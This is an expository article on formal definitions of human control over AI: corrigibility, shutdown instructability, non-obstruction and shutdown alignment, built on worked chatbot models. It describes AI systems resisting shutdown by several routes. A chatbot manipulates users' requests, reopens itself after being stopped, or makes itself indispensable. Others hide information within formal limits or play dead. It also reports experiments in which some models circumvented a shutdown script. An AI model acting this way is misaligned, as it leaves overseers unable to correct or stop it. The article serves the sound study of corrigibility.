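# Formal definitions of human control that require corrections to take effect

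## Why a working off switch does not guarantee control

People control an AI system when they can stop or change it and doing so affects what happens. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts such corrections, assists with them, and does not manipulate the people who give them. The people entitled to correct the system are its principal or overseer. Most formal work on the subject examines the simplest correction, an instruction to shut down, and the conditions an AI must meet for that instruction to give the principal real control.

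A working off switch is not enough to guarantee control, and Carey and Everitt (2023) use a chatbot to show why in *Human Control*. They imagine a highly competent future chatbot that its developers trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. Some users enjoy the conversation, but others would be better off without it. Suppose the chatbot has a stop button that works perfectly.

A chatbot's off button can work and still not give the user control. Suppose a user would be better off leaving, but when she reaches for the button, the chatbot steers the conversation to something she can't resist discussing, and she stays. Another time she does press it and the window closes, but the chatbot opens a new one and continues the conversation. Or suppose that over some months she has given it her calendar, her correspondence and the only copy of her notes. She now wishes she had never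 started, but losing all of that would hurt more than putting up with the chatbot, so she leaves it on, which is the right choice in her situation.

Three questions come apart here:

- Can the principal use the switch, at a price she can bear?
- Will she use it when she should?
- Does using it change what happens?

Pressing the off switch in a laboratory and watching the program exit shows that the switch was connected to that program on that day, but very little about whether people control the program.

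Switching off an AI system tends to do more harm as the system takes on more responsibilities. Carey and Everitt mention an AI in charge of an electricity network, where cutting the power to the AI could be dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which civilisation might fail, argues that whole societies can find control difficult long before shutdown becomes impossible. Once AI-run processes spread through infrastructure and institutions, people who want to intervene have to find the process responsible, coordinate with each other, have an independent alternative to fall back on, and know which consequences a shutdown can still prevent. This is an argument about what intervention would require, not a measurement, but it shows that whether people can turn an AI off depends partly on the infrastructure and institutions around it.

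Whether people will use the switch when they should depends on what they know. Lies and threats can keep someone from pressing it, and withholding information can be as effective. For example, a user who never finds out that a chatbot is disrupting her sleep has no reason to turn it off.

The meaning of "off" is not always clear. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an AI that has begun to put up a building when the shutdown signal arrives. Dropping control of the heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if the AI first has to take down what it has built, parts of the AI must keep running for hours or days.

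Soares and colleagues give the standard argument for expecting an AI to interfere with its own off switch. They consider an agent that maximises a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For almost any such function, the agent can score higher by continuing to operate than by stopping, so by default it has a reason to prevent shutdown, even if nobody gave it survival as a goal. The chatbot, for example, stops adding minutes when a conversation ends. A simple program can't act on such a reason, but an agent with enough autonomy and general intelligence could disable the shutdown code, block access to the button, talk its programmers out of pressing it, or build other agents that have no button. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of interruptible AI, likewise distinguishes AI from ordinary engineered systems by its ability to model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat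 it. The study adds that some of what makes an agent useful, such as patience over time, can strengthen the incentive to manipulate the button.

### The criteria of 2015

Soares and colleagues introduced corrigibility as a technical problem and gave it four criteria. A corrigible AI must:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
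3. tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tell the programmers;
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, which means that any agents it creates must be corrigible too.

The list already covers much more than a button. It is also informal, and its authors were open about this: they wrote that they were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour entails. The hard words are all left undefined. If the chatbot changes the subject to something its user loves, is that manipulation or good conversation? How much effort should an AI spend on keeping its successors correctable? (Not unlimited effort, since an agent told to do so at all costs might spend valuable resources checking and rechecking that it can still be shut down.)

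Soares and colleagues think it is generally unsatisfactory to skip the definitions and penalise bad behaviour directly, with one penalty for deceiving people, another for blocking the button, and so on. An agent that gains by misleading its programmers, but is penalised for whatever its utility function counts as "deception", has an incentive to look for ways of misleading them that fall outside the definition. Soares and colleagues object to the search itself, even if it is likely to fail, because a system that runs it is already working against its makers. They compare this to a toaster design that burns the bread, which nobody would fix by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. The narrower lesson for anyone writing a definition is that a capable optimiser may find any gap between the formal condition and what people meant by it.

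Later authors often narrow the problem to make it tractable. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) considers only shutdown requests, whether or not they come through a button, and sets aside deception, repair and the preservation of safety measures. It requires the right behaviour only in specified circumstances, and it drops the requirement in earlier versions of the problem that an agent must not cause its own shutdown. If an agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe, it might be better for the agent to encourage people to stop it. So even the short list of things a corrigible AI must not do is open to dispute.

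### The chatbot as a causal model

Making the criteria exact takes a little machinery, and the chatbot is small enough to show all of it. Carey and Everitt describe the case with six variables:

- $L$, the user's values: 1 if she is better off with the conversation, 0 if she is better off without it, with equal probability.
- $M$, the chatbot's first decision: 1 if it manipulates her, 0 if it doesn't.
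- $H$, her request: 0 if she asks it to shut down, 1 if she lets it go on. Without manipulation $H = L$, so she asks for what suits her. Manipulation flips the request, to $H = 1 - L$.
- $O$, the chatbot's second decision: 0 to stop, 1 to carry on.
- $S$, what actually happens: 0 if the system has shut down, 1 if it is still running. Here $S = O$.
- $U$, the user's utility, given by $U = S(2L - 1)$. That comes to 0 if the chatbot has stopped, +1 if it is running and she is better off with it, and −1 if it is running and she isn't.

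A causal diagram draws each variable as a point, with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. Here the arrows run from $M$ and $L$ to $H$, from $H$ to $O$, from $O$ to $S$, and from $S$ and $L$ to $U$. An arrow into a decision, however, shows what the agent can observe when it decides. The chatbot sees the request, but no arrow leads from $L$ to $O$ because it can't look up her values. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw the same kind of diagram for a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The choice of post affects clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. The system's designers want it to fit posts to people's interests and leave their opinions alone, and they can express this with the diagram because the two effects follow separate paths. In the chatbot's diagram, manipulation happens on the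 arrow from $M$ to $H$, and disobedience between $H$ and $S$.

A policy is the rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it can observe. The chatbot's policy specifies whether it manipulates and what it does after each of the two possible requests. There are two options for manipulation and four combinations of responses to the requests, so there are eight policies.

Expected utility is the average of $U$ over everything uncertain, weighted by probability. Note that this is the user's utility. The chatbot's own training target, minutes of conversation, is a different quantity, and the trouble comes from the difference between them. Zero stands for a neutral level. Carey and Everitt work out the value for the chatbot that neither manipulates nor disobeys, and the same equations give the other rows of this table:

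| Policy | User better off without the chat | User better off with it | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation, obeys | 0 (stops) | +1 (runs) | 1/2 |
| Manipulates, obeys | −1 (runs) | 0 (stops) | −1/2 |
| No manipulation, ignores requests | −1 (runs) | +1 (runs) | 0 |

The chatbot in the middle row obeys every request and its switch always works, but its users do worse on average than users of a chatbot with no switch. This is because it also obeys corrupted requests, which doesn't help anyone.

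The manipulation in this model is crude. It scrambles requests in both directions, so half of all users still leave, and a chatbot trained only to prolong conversation would gain nothing from it. The model shows what manipulation does to the user but doesn't explain why a system would manipulate.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves everything upstream of it unchanged. Applying do($H = 0$) means replacing the rule that produces the user's request with the value 0, then recomputing everything downstream. The result is $S = 0$ for the obedient chatbot and $S = 1$ for the one that opens a new window, which exposes the second chatbot's fault.

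The intervention do($H = 0$) differs from looking at the occasions when users asked the chatbot to stop. With an honest chatbot, only users who are better off without it ask it to stop, so the record covers only them. Under do($H = 0$), the request comes from both kinds of user in equal numbers, as if someone had pressed the button for them. The difference matters most for a very persuasive chatbot. If it talks every user out of pressing the button, the record contains no requests and therefore no disobedience. The chatbot would satisfy a definition based on the record, but the intervention would still test what happens when a request comes.

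The last tool is the counterfactual utility, $U_{S=0}$, which measures how well things would have gone for the same user had the system shut down. The calculation changes only $S$ and holds fixed everything that shaped her situation, including her values and what the chatbot had already done to her. For example, a manipulated user might be better off without the chat. If her actual utility is −1 and her counterfactual utility is 0, letting the chatbot run lowers her utility by 1. Forcing the shutdown measures the value of stopping, whether or not the AI would have stopped, whereas forcing the request tests whether an instruction gets through.

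In the six-variable model, shutdown always leaves the user at 0, so the model leaves out the chatbot that holds her notes and calendar. This case is easy to add. Suppose carrying on is worth −1 to her and shutdown is worth −3 because of everything she would lose. A well-informed user then won't ask for shutdown, so the chatbot passes any definition that only compares carrying on with shutdown. To catch it, a definition must also compare shutdown with a neutral level, which someone has to specify.

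Formal definitions of control fall into two families. One sets conditions on a single shutdown decision. It includes Carey and Everitt's definition, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarizes as three conditions: the AI shuts down when asked, people know enough to ask when stopping would be better, and stopping does no harm. The definition covers only a single yes-or-no instruction, but Carey and Everitt regard this as a snapshot of a longer interaction in which the AI could shut down at any moment, and a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction. The other family measures how much influence people keep. Its definitions compare the outcomes of different human choices, and the smaller the difference, the less control people have, whether or not anyone tries to shut the AI down.

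## Shutdown instructability: obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call an AI shutdown instructable if it meets their three conditions: obedience, vigilance and caution. Such an AI is provably beneficial in the modest sense that the human's expected utility is at least zero.

### The shutdown problem

The chatbot is one instance of what Carey and Everitt call a shutdown problem. This is any causal model that contains the chain

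$$D_1 \dashrightarrow H \dashrightarrow D_2 \dashrightarrow S \dashrightarrow U$$

where a broken arrow stands for a path that may pass through other variables.

- $D_1$ is what the AI decides before the human makes her request. For the chatbot, this is whether to manipulate her.
- $H$ is the request, with $H = 0$ meaning "shut down".
- $D_2$ is what the AI decides afterwards, such as whether to obey.
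- $S$ is the shutdown event. It equals 0 if the AI and any sub-agents have shut down.
- $U$ is the human's utility, which can be any real number.

When the model represents one moment in a longer interaction, $D_2$ is the AI's decision at that moment and $D_1$ covers all its earlier decisions. For a chatbot in its third month, $D_1$ includes its decisions to collect the user's notes during the first two months.

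In the chatbot model, the decision to obey and the shutdown event always agree, since $S = O$. In other cases they can differ. An AI that has created sub-agents which ignore instructions may decide to stop but fail to shut down, because the sub-agents continue its work. A person can also unplug a robot, and then her command brings about the shutdown whatever the robot decides. If the model recorded only the decision to obey, an AI could pass by making shutdown impossible and then trying its best to stop. With $S$ as a separate variable, that AI fails because of what it did at $D_1$.

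An earlier model, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), has a robot choose between acting at once, switching itself off, and waiting while a human decides whether to switch it off. Carey and Everitt allow any set of options at both of the AI's decisions. The earlier analysis assumed a more or less rational human, but they also allow any rule for how the human behaves, including a foolish one. They need this freedom to represent manipulation, because a manipulated person may ask for the wrong thing.

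### Obedience

An AI with policy $\pi$ is obedient if

$$P^{\pi}(S = 0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 0)) = 1.$$

If someone forces the request to be "shut down", the AI and its sub-agents are certain to shut down. The chatbot that opens a new window fails this test, but the chatbot that does what the user asks passes it, whether or not it manipulates her first.

The weak version of the definition replaces this with obedience in situations that actually occur:

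$$P^{\pi}(S \neq 0,\ H = 0) = 0.$$

Under the weak condition, there must be no chance that the human asks for shutdown and the AI keeps running. Suppose a company offers its chatbot only to people who enjoy it and are better off with it. The chatbot meets the weak condition because nobody ever asks it to stop, but it fails the strong one because it would ignore such a request. Its users do well as long as they keep liking it, but if they stop liking it, they cannot shut it down.

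Disobedience can do harm even if the human gives good instructions and stopping is harmless. The honest chatbot that ignores every request averages 0 when equal numbers of users are better and worse off with the conversation, so it counts as beneficial even though nobody can stop it. If only one user in four is better off, the average falls to $\frac14 - \frac34 = -\frac12$, even though all the users who want to leave know it and ask.

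Carey and Everitt's manipulate-invert policy is a stranger case. This chatbot manipulates the user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks. It therefore runs for the users who benefit and stops for the others, and it scores $\frac12$, the same as the honest and obedient chatbot. But it keeps running if someone presses the stop button on a user's behalf, so good average results don't show that an AI takes instructions.

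Experimenters can test obedience fairly directly, because they can issue the request themselves. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script instead. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got round the shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling the models to comply cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Unclear instructions may have been part of the problem, because the resistance disappeared when a DeepMind team explained to three leading models how to shut themselves down.

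An AI that disobeys in even 2% of trials fails a definition that requires obedience with probability one. Never disobeying in the trials wouldn't establish obedience either, because they cover only one task, while the definition applies to every situation the AI might be in when the shutdown request arrives.

A test of obedience also has to identify shutdown correctly. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, describe an AI that "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. A tester who records this state as $S = 0$ will pass an AI that can still act. Carey and Everitt don't settle what shutdown means for complicated systems. They write that the AI would ideally stop influencing the world and hand control back to the user responsibly. They think researchers have given the question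 too little attention.

Gunter and colleagues use a looser condition than obedience, requiring only that the AI reach a shutdown state at some point. They acknowledge that such an AI can resist for a while, and even interfere with the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later.

### Vigilance

The AI must also leave the human able to give the right instruction. She is vigilant if

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid pa^H] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H] \implies H = 0.$$

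Here $pa^H$ stands for the values of all the variables that feed directly into her request, which Carey and Everitt treat as the information available to her. The left side of the inequality is her expected utility given that information and the AI's actual policy, and the right side is what she could expect if the AI shut down. When the left side is lower, she has to ask for shutdown. The AI ensures vigilance if this condition holds with probability one.

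Vigilance requires that whenever the human lets the AI continue, she does at least as well in expectation as she would have if it had stopped. Unnecessary shutdown requests don't violate this condition, so a person who always presses the button is vigilant however little she knows. Carey and Everitt point out that knowing more about what the AI will do allows her to be vigilant while pressing the button less often.

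The expectations use the true probabilities, not the human's estimates of them. Suppose an AI tells its user that everything is fine, but among users who hear this message, continuing is worse on average than stopping. A user who believes the message and continues isn't vigilant, even if her choice seemed sensible to her. Under this definition, the fault is the AI's, because it failed to ensure vigilance.

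The manipulative but obedient chatbot meets the obedience condition because it stops whenever a user asks, and the caution condition because stopping leaves the user at the neutral level. Vigilance fails because the chatbot talks half of all users into staying when they would be better off leaving.

However, vigilance does not rule out manipulation. The manipulate-invert chatbot corrupts every request, and only the obedience test excludes it. It still satisfies the vigilance formula because it stops by itself for the users who are better off without it, so no user does worse than she would have under shutdown.

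### Caution

An obedient AI with a vigilant user can still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, like the chatbot that holds the only copy of a user's notes. In this example, letting the chatbot continue is worth −1 to the user and shutting it down is worth −3, so vigilance doesn't require her to press the button.

Caution closes this loophole by requiring that

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0.$$

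Forced shutdown must leave the human, on average, no worse off than the neutral level. The chatbot with the notes scores −3 and fails. To pass, it would have to let her keep copies elsewhere or make its shutdown harmless some other way. An AI running an electricity network would need a safe way to hand over control before it stopped.

The table compares the five chatbots. The first four use the payoffs of the chatbot model with equal numbers of both kinds of user.

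| Chatbot | Obedience | Vigilance | Caution | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, obeys | yes | yes | yes | 1/2 |
| Honest, ignores requests | no | yes | yes | 0 |
| Manipulates, obeys | yes | no | yes | −1/2 |
| Manipulates, does the opposite | no | yes | yes | 1/2 |
| Holds her only notes, obeys | yes | yes | no | −1 |

Carey and Everitt say caution means that the AI can always be shut down without disutility. Their formula is weaker, because it averages over everyone. Suppose a shutdown would leave three users in four at +1, because they keep something useful they learned from the chatbot, and the fourth at −3. The average is $\frac34 - \frac34 = 0$, so the chatbot is cautious. If continuing is worth −1 to the fourth user, the chatbot harms her but shutting it down would harm her more, which is the situation caution was meant to prevent. A stricter condition could require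 shutdown to be harmless in every situation the human might be in, but fewer useful systems would meet it.

Carey and Everitt note that one can shift any utility function so that zero falls at the required level, but someone still has to choose that level. If zero is the user's life before she had the chatbot, then a chatbot that has absorbed all her notes fails. But every chatbot passes, even one that has made itself indispensable, if zero is her life as it would be tomorrow without the chatbot.

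### Why shutdown instructability implies benefit

Carey and Everitt prove in Proposition 6 that any shutdown instructable policy $\pi$ is beneficial, meaning $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \geq 0$. They divide the situations $pa^H$ in which the human might have to decide into two groups. The first group, $A$, contains every $pa^H$ that has positive probability and in which she can expect to do worse under the AI's policy than under shutdown.

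In the situations in $A$, a vigilant human asks for shutdown. Obedience guarantees that the AI would shut down if this request were forced. She is already making the request, so forcing it changes nothing, and the AI shuts down. Her expected utility therefore equals what it would be under forced shutdown.

$A$ contains every situation in which continuing is worse than stopping. In the remaining situations, her expected utility is therefore at least what it would be under forced shutdown.

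Averaging over both groups gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] &= \sum_{pa \in A} P^{\pi}(pa)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid pa] + \sum_{pa \notin A} P^{\pi}(pa)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid pa] \\
&\geq \sum_{pa \in A} P^{\pi}(pa)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid pa] + \sum_{pa \notin A} P^{\pi}(pa)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid pa] \\
&= \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The last inequality is caution.

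(A careful reader may notice that $A$ turns out to be empty. If the AI shuts down in some situation, the human can't be doing worse there than under shutdown, so the situation doesn't belong in $A$ after all. This does no damage to the proof. It means that a shutdown instructable AI never leaves her in a situation where, on the information she has, she should expect to do worse than if it had stopped.)

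The honest, obedient chatbot does better than the theorem requires: its users average $\frac12$, and under forced shutdown they would average 0.

Obedience and vigilance ensure that the human's expected utility is at least $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]$, what it would be if the AI stopped. This is a weak guarantee if stopping would be a disaster. The chatbot with the notes meets it, since its utility of −1 is better than the −3 from stopping. Caution adds a lower bound on the expected utility of shutdown.

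The proof uses only obedience to requests that the human actually makes, so weakly shutdown instructable policies are beneficial too. The strong version matters when people's values change, and Carey and Everitt use it in a later theorem about non-obstruction.

"Beneficial" is a weak requirement. An AI that shuts down as soon as anyone starts it is useless, but it is shutdown instructable as long as stopping does no harm. It obeys, and it never does worse than shutdown because it always shuts down. Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* takes as its starting point, avoids this by also requiring that the AI otherwise pursue its goals competently. Carey and Everitt's definition has no such requirement. It is a constraint on an AI that somebody wants to use for something, and does not itself make the AI useful.

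### Hidden information

The theorem concerns averages, given what the human can see, which leaves more room for concealment than Carey and Everitt suggest. In a constructed example, letting an AI continue is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, and stopping it is worth 0 either way. The AI knows which case holds and hides it.

| | AI hides the case | AI discloses it |
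|---|---|---|
| Good case (probability 0.9) | runs, +1 | runs, +1 |
| Bad case (probability 0.1) | runs, −5 | she stops it, 0 |
| Expected utility | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Without the information, the human can only judge by the average, $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$. This is better than the 0 she gets from stopping, so she never presses the button and still counts as vigilant. If the AI would stop when asked, it is obedient, and it is also cautious because stopping leaves her at 0. It is therefore shutdown instructable, and Proposition 6 holds, since 0.4 is above zero. But in one case out of ten, the AI carries on doing serious harm only because the human doesn't know about it.

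Carey and Everitt name threats, deception and withholding information as the main ways a powerful AI might manipulate people to avoid shutdown. They say a cautious agent that ensures vigilance "cannot influence the human in these ways". This is too strong, at least for withheld information, because the AI in the example meets every condition while withholding a fact that would have led the human to shut it down.

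A narrower claim does hold: the definition rules out hiding information when this leads the human to accept something that is bad on average, but permits it when the benefit outweighs the harm on average. Let the probability of the bad case be $p$, so that continuing blindly is worth $(1 - p) - 5p = 1 - 6p$. Once $p$ exceeds one sixth, this is negative, and a vigilant human who can't tell the cases apart has to stop the AI every time. An AI that wants to keep running then has to tell her when things are going well. Below one sixth, the AI can conceal which case she is in and still keep running. Not knowing loses her $5p$ in expected value, which is nearly all the value she could have had as $p$ approaches one sixth.

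Risk aversion does not save the stronger claim, although a person might reasonably refuse a one-in-ten chance of something terrible even when the average outcome is good. Carey and Everitt assume that the utility function already includes any risk aversion, so the −5 reflects it. If the bad outcome deserves more weight, its utility should be lower than −5, and the same problem then arises when that outcome is less probable.

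Private information causes trouble even when the AI wants exactly what the human wants. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a user who wants an AI's help to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the code it has obtained was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these values:

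| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits for permission and can't tell her which code it has. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she stops it, and +2 on version 2.0, so she lets it run. She is vigilant, the AI is obedient and cautious, and the expected payoff is 1. Here too she allows harmful code to run in one case, because she can't tell the old code from the new on version 2.0.

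Garber and colleagues show that the user and the AI could do better if the AI ran old code without asking her and waited for her decision only when it had new code. This raises the expected payoff to 7/4, so an AI that shares the user's goals has a reason to bypass her even though she is perfectly rational. If the AI could tell her which code it had, she would block both bad combinations. The expected payoff would then rise to $(3 + 5)/4 = 2$, and she would stay in charge throughout.

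In this example, full disclosure removes the conflict between control and good results, but partial disclosure may not. Garber and colleagues prove that more communication never lowers the best payoff the human and AI can reach together, but they also find cases where adding a limited channel makes the AI defer to the human less often under the best policy.

### A property of the AI and the human together

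Whether an AI is shutdown instructable depends on its user as well as on the AI. If the honest, obedient chatbot has a user who never thinks about whether to stop, $H$ is always 1 in the model. The chatbot behaves as before, but users like this stay even when they would be better off leaving, and then they get −1. Vigilance fails, and the expected utility drops from ½ to 0. If only one in four of these users benefits from the conversation, it is −½.

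If a user always presses the shutdown button, any obedient and cautious AI is shutdown instructable, because the AI doesn't have to do anything to make her vigilant. Carey and Everitt accept this dependence on the user and describe shutdown instructability as a joint property, which an agent has only relative to a particular human and interaction.

An AI with an inattentive user can remind her, explain what it is about to do, or make the relevant facts hard to miss. It can also stop by itself whenever she would be better off without it. The vigilance condition then holds even if she pays no attention, because letting the AI run never leaves her worse off. But this requires the AI to know when she would be better off without it, which it was supposed to learn from her.

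Evaluation results therefore don't automatically carry over from one group of people to another. A developer might find that trained testers stop a chatbot whenever they should, then release it to people who are lonely, tired or using it at three in the morning. The obedience result may still hold if the software and its sub-agents respond to shutdown requests in the same way, but the developer has to test vigilance again with the new users.

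### The circularity objection

The definitions of vigilance and caution both contain $U$, the human's true utility, so Carey and Everitt call these concepts value-laden. Obedience isn't value-laden, though the AI needs to understand what shutdown is.

$U$ has to be the true utility because any substitute would change what the theorem guarantees. Suppose the chatbot's developers replaced $U$ with minutes of conversation. Continuing would always score higher than stopping, so a user who never pressed the button would count as vigilant. A chatbot that talks everyone into staying could then pass all three tests, as long as it would stop if someone asked, but Proposition 6 would guarantee only that the number of minutes is not negative.

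But if the definition needs the true utility function, it seems to need something that would make an off switch unnecessary. *The Off-Switch Game* mentions in a footnote that a robot that knew exactly what the human wanted might seem to need no off switch, because it would always do what she wanted. Carey and Everitt raise the objection to their own work. To impose their conditions directly, a developer would need an accurate model of the environment and the human's utility function. A developer who had both could build an AI that maximises that function, which would make instructions unnecessary or at least much less useful. Worse, the purpose of corrigibility was to protect people against mistakes in the AI's utility function.

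They reply that the definition can serve as a target. Developers can try to approximate vigilance and caution with methods that don't require full knowledge of anyone's values, and the formulas specify what those methods have to achieve. For vigilance, they suggest having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, training the AI to spell out the consequences of its plans, and inspecting its internal workings for signs of lying. For caution, they suggest penalties that favour actions with small or reversible effects. They expect some existing methods to fall short, because vigilance with probability one is a strict requirement, and leave it to future work to determine when an approximation is good enough.

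This reply seems right but incomplete. The human in the model doesn't have to write down her utility function to be vigilant. The chatbot's user knows that she wants to leave without having a formula for it, and when she asks, information about her values reaches the AI through $H$. An AI can help her be vigilant by telling her the truth about what it is doing, which doesn't require knowing what she wants. But nobody can verify that the conditions hold without knowing her values.

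The proof of Proposition 6 also gives a rough idea of what an approximation costs. Suppose an obedient AI leaves the human non-vigilant in situations with total probability $\delta$, and that in those situations continuing is worse than stopping by at most $B$. The same sum then gives

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] - \delta B.$$

If vigilance fails once in a thousand times, the guarantee weakens by 0.01 when the most the human can lose is 10, but by 1,000 when she can lose a million, which leaves it worth very little. Approximate vigilance may be adequate for a chatbot that can only waste someone's evening. It is much less reassuring for an AI that could do catastrophic harm, which is where people most want the guarantee.

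Later proposals mostly assume the value-laden conditions or leave them to be met by other means. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes how to modify an AI's goal to address obedience, but leaves vigilance and caution to the developer's original goal. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) objects that Carey and Everitt's framework assumes access to an explicit human utility baseline, which limits its practical use. But Nayebi's own proof that a corrigible AI benefits people applies Proposition 6, which requires assuming that the overseer is vigilant and that shutdown does no harm on average.

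## Control tested by changing what people want: non-obstruction and shutdown alignment

Shutdown instructability protects a user with one particular set of values. But people change their minds, and developers can be wrong about what people wanted in the first place. In 2020 Alexander Turner suggested testing whether an AI would have stood in people's way if they had wanted something else. He calls an AI non-obstructive if it passes, and argues that non-obstruction is the underlying reason for wanting AI to be corrigible. Carey and Everitt restate the test for shutdown problems and prove that an AI passes their version exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

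### Turner's test

Turner imagines a game in which a person decides whether to switch on an AI. A goal $P$ gives a score to every way the game can end. The function $\text{pol}(P)$ describes how the person would act if $P$ were her goal, so it reflects her abilities as well as her wishes. An AI with policy $\pi$ is non-obstructive for a set of goals $\mathcal{G}$ if

$$V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{on} \mid \pi) \;\geq\; V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{off} \mid \pi) \quad \text{for every } P \in \mathcal{G}.$$

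The left side is her expected score, judged by $P$, if she switches the AI on and then pursues $P$. The right side is her expected score if she leaves it off. The condition must hold for each goal separately, so a large gain on one goal can't make up for a loss on another.

In Turner's toy version, the game can end with pancakes, doughnuts or dogs. Without the AI, the person can get doughnuts or dogs but doesn't know how to get pancakes. Once the AI is on, it picks the ending and she has no more moves. The scores below are invented. The last column adds a different AI that makes pancakes possible and leaves the choice to her.

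| Her goal | AI off | AI always picks pancakes | AI adds pancakes, she picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes 3, doughnuts 2, dogs 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Doughnuts 3, anything else 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dogs 3, anything else 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The pancake AI is good for a person who wants pancakes, but it obstructs her if she wants anything else. An AI that always picked doughnuts, or always picked dogs, would likewise fail some other goal. The AI in the last column does well on all three goals without knowing which one she has, because she makes the choice herself, based on her goal.

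Turner argues for corrigibility because developers wouldn't know exactly which goal to write, even if they could make an AI pursue any goal they wrote down. An AI that lets people correct it is a hedge against that ignorance.

On this view corrigibility is a means to non-obstruction, and an AI can have either property without the other. An AI that lets people correct it can still obstruct them if it acts too fast for them to correct it in time. An AI that gives people resources and then leaves them to run their own lives doesn't obstruct them, even if they can't correct it. In a comment on Turner's proposal, Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might nevertheless be the only way to be non-obstructive. The obvious alternative to corrigibility is an AI that does what people want without waiting for instructions.

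### Shutdown alignment

Shutdown instructability needs somebody to supervise the AI constantly, which isn't always practical. A person who leaves an AI running overnight can't press a button when something goes wrong at four in the morning. Carey and Everitt therefore define an alternative in which the AI makes the decision. A policy $\pi$ is shutdown aligned if, for every situation $pa^H$ with positive probability,

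$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid pa^H] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H] \implies P^{\pi}(S = 0 \mid pa^H) = 1.$$

The condition on the left also appears in the definition of vigilance. When it holds, vigilance requires the human to ask for shutdown, while shutdown alignment requires the AI to shut down whether or not she asks. Shutdown alignment also allows the AI to shut down when it doesn't need to.

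The definition has a simpler form. If the AI is certain to shut down in some situation, her expected utility there is the same as under forced shutdown, so the strict inequality can't hold. A policy is therefore shutdown aligned exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid pa^H] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H]$$

in every situation that can occur. Averaging over those situations gives $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]$, and caution makes the right side at least zero. This proves Proposition 8, which says that any cautious and shutdown aligned policy is beneficial. Proposition 9 says that every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned. If a vigilant human asks whenever she should and the AI obeys, then the AI stops whenever it should.

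The reverse is false, and the manipulate-invert chatbot shows why:

| User | Her request | What the chatbot does | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better off with the chat | shut down | carries on | +1 |
| Better off without it | carry on | shuts down | 0 |

The chatbot is shutdown aligned because it shuts down exactly when it should, but it doesn't follow instructions. It treats the user's request as evidence about her values and acts on what it infers.

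A shutdown aligned system can also work out what people want without manipulating them. Carey and Everitt expect that a real system would typically infer it from past interactions or other data. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries to serve a person's values, which it must learn from their behaviour, aims at shutdown alignment in this sense.

The weakness is that the AI has to be right. Suppose a chatbot ignores requests and guesses from other evidence whether each user is better off with it, and is right 90% of the time for both kinds of user. It averages a respectable $\frac12(0.9) - \frac12(0.1) = 0.4$. But it is not shutdown aligned, because it sometimes keeps running for a user who needs it to stop, even if she tells it that it has guessed wrong.

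### When alignment requires following instructions

An AI that is unsure what people want may have no way to be shutdown aligned except to let them say so and then do as they ask. Theorem 10 tries to make this exact. It says that a shutdown aligned policy is weakly shutdown instructable if four conditions hold:

- (a) The AI doesn't shut down every time regardless.
- (b) Its decision determines whether it shuts down, so $D_2 = S$.
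- (c) It is uncertain about the human's values. If she asks for shutdown, or isn't vigilant, then for all the AI knows shutdown may be the better option.
- (d) It is cautious.

Caution is on the list only because weak shutdown instructability includes it. The argument relies mostly on uncertainty. Suppose the user asks the AI to stop and the AI can't rule out that stopping is better for her. If it carries on anyway, it will sometimes do so when it should have stopped, which violates shutdown alignment. A shutdown-aligned AI therefore has to obey the request.

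Condition (c) allows the manipulate-invert chatbot to continue when she asks it to stop. The chatbot knows that it has reversed her request, so it can be sure that she is better off if it continues.

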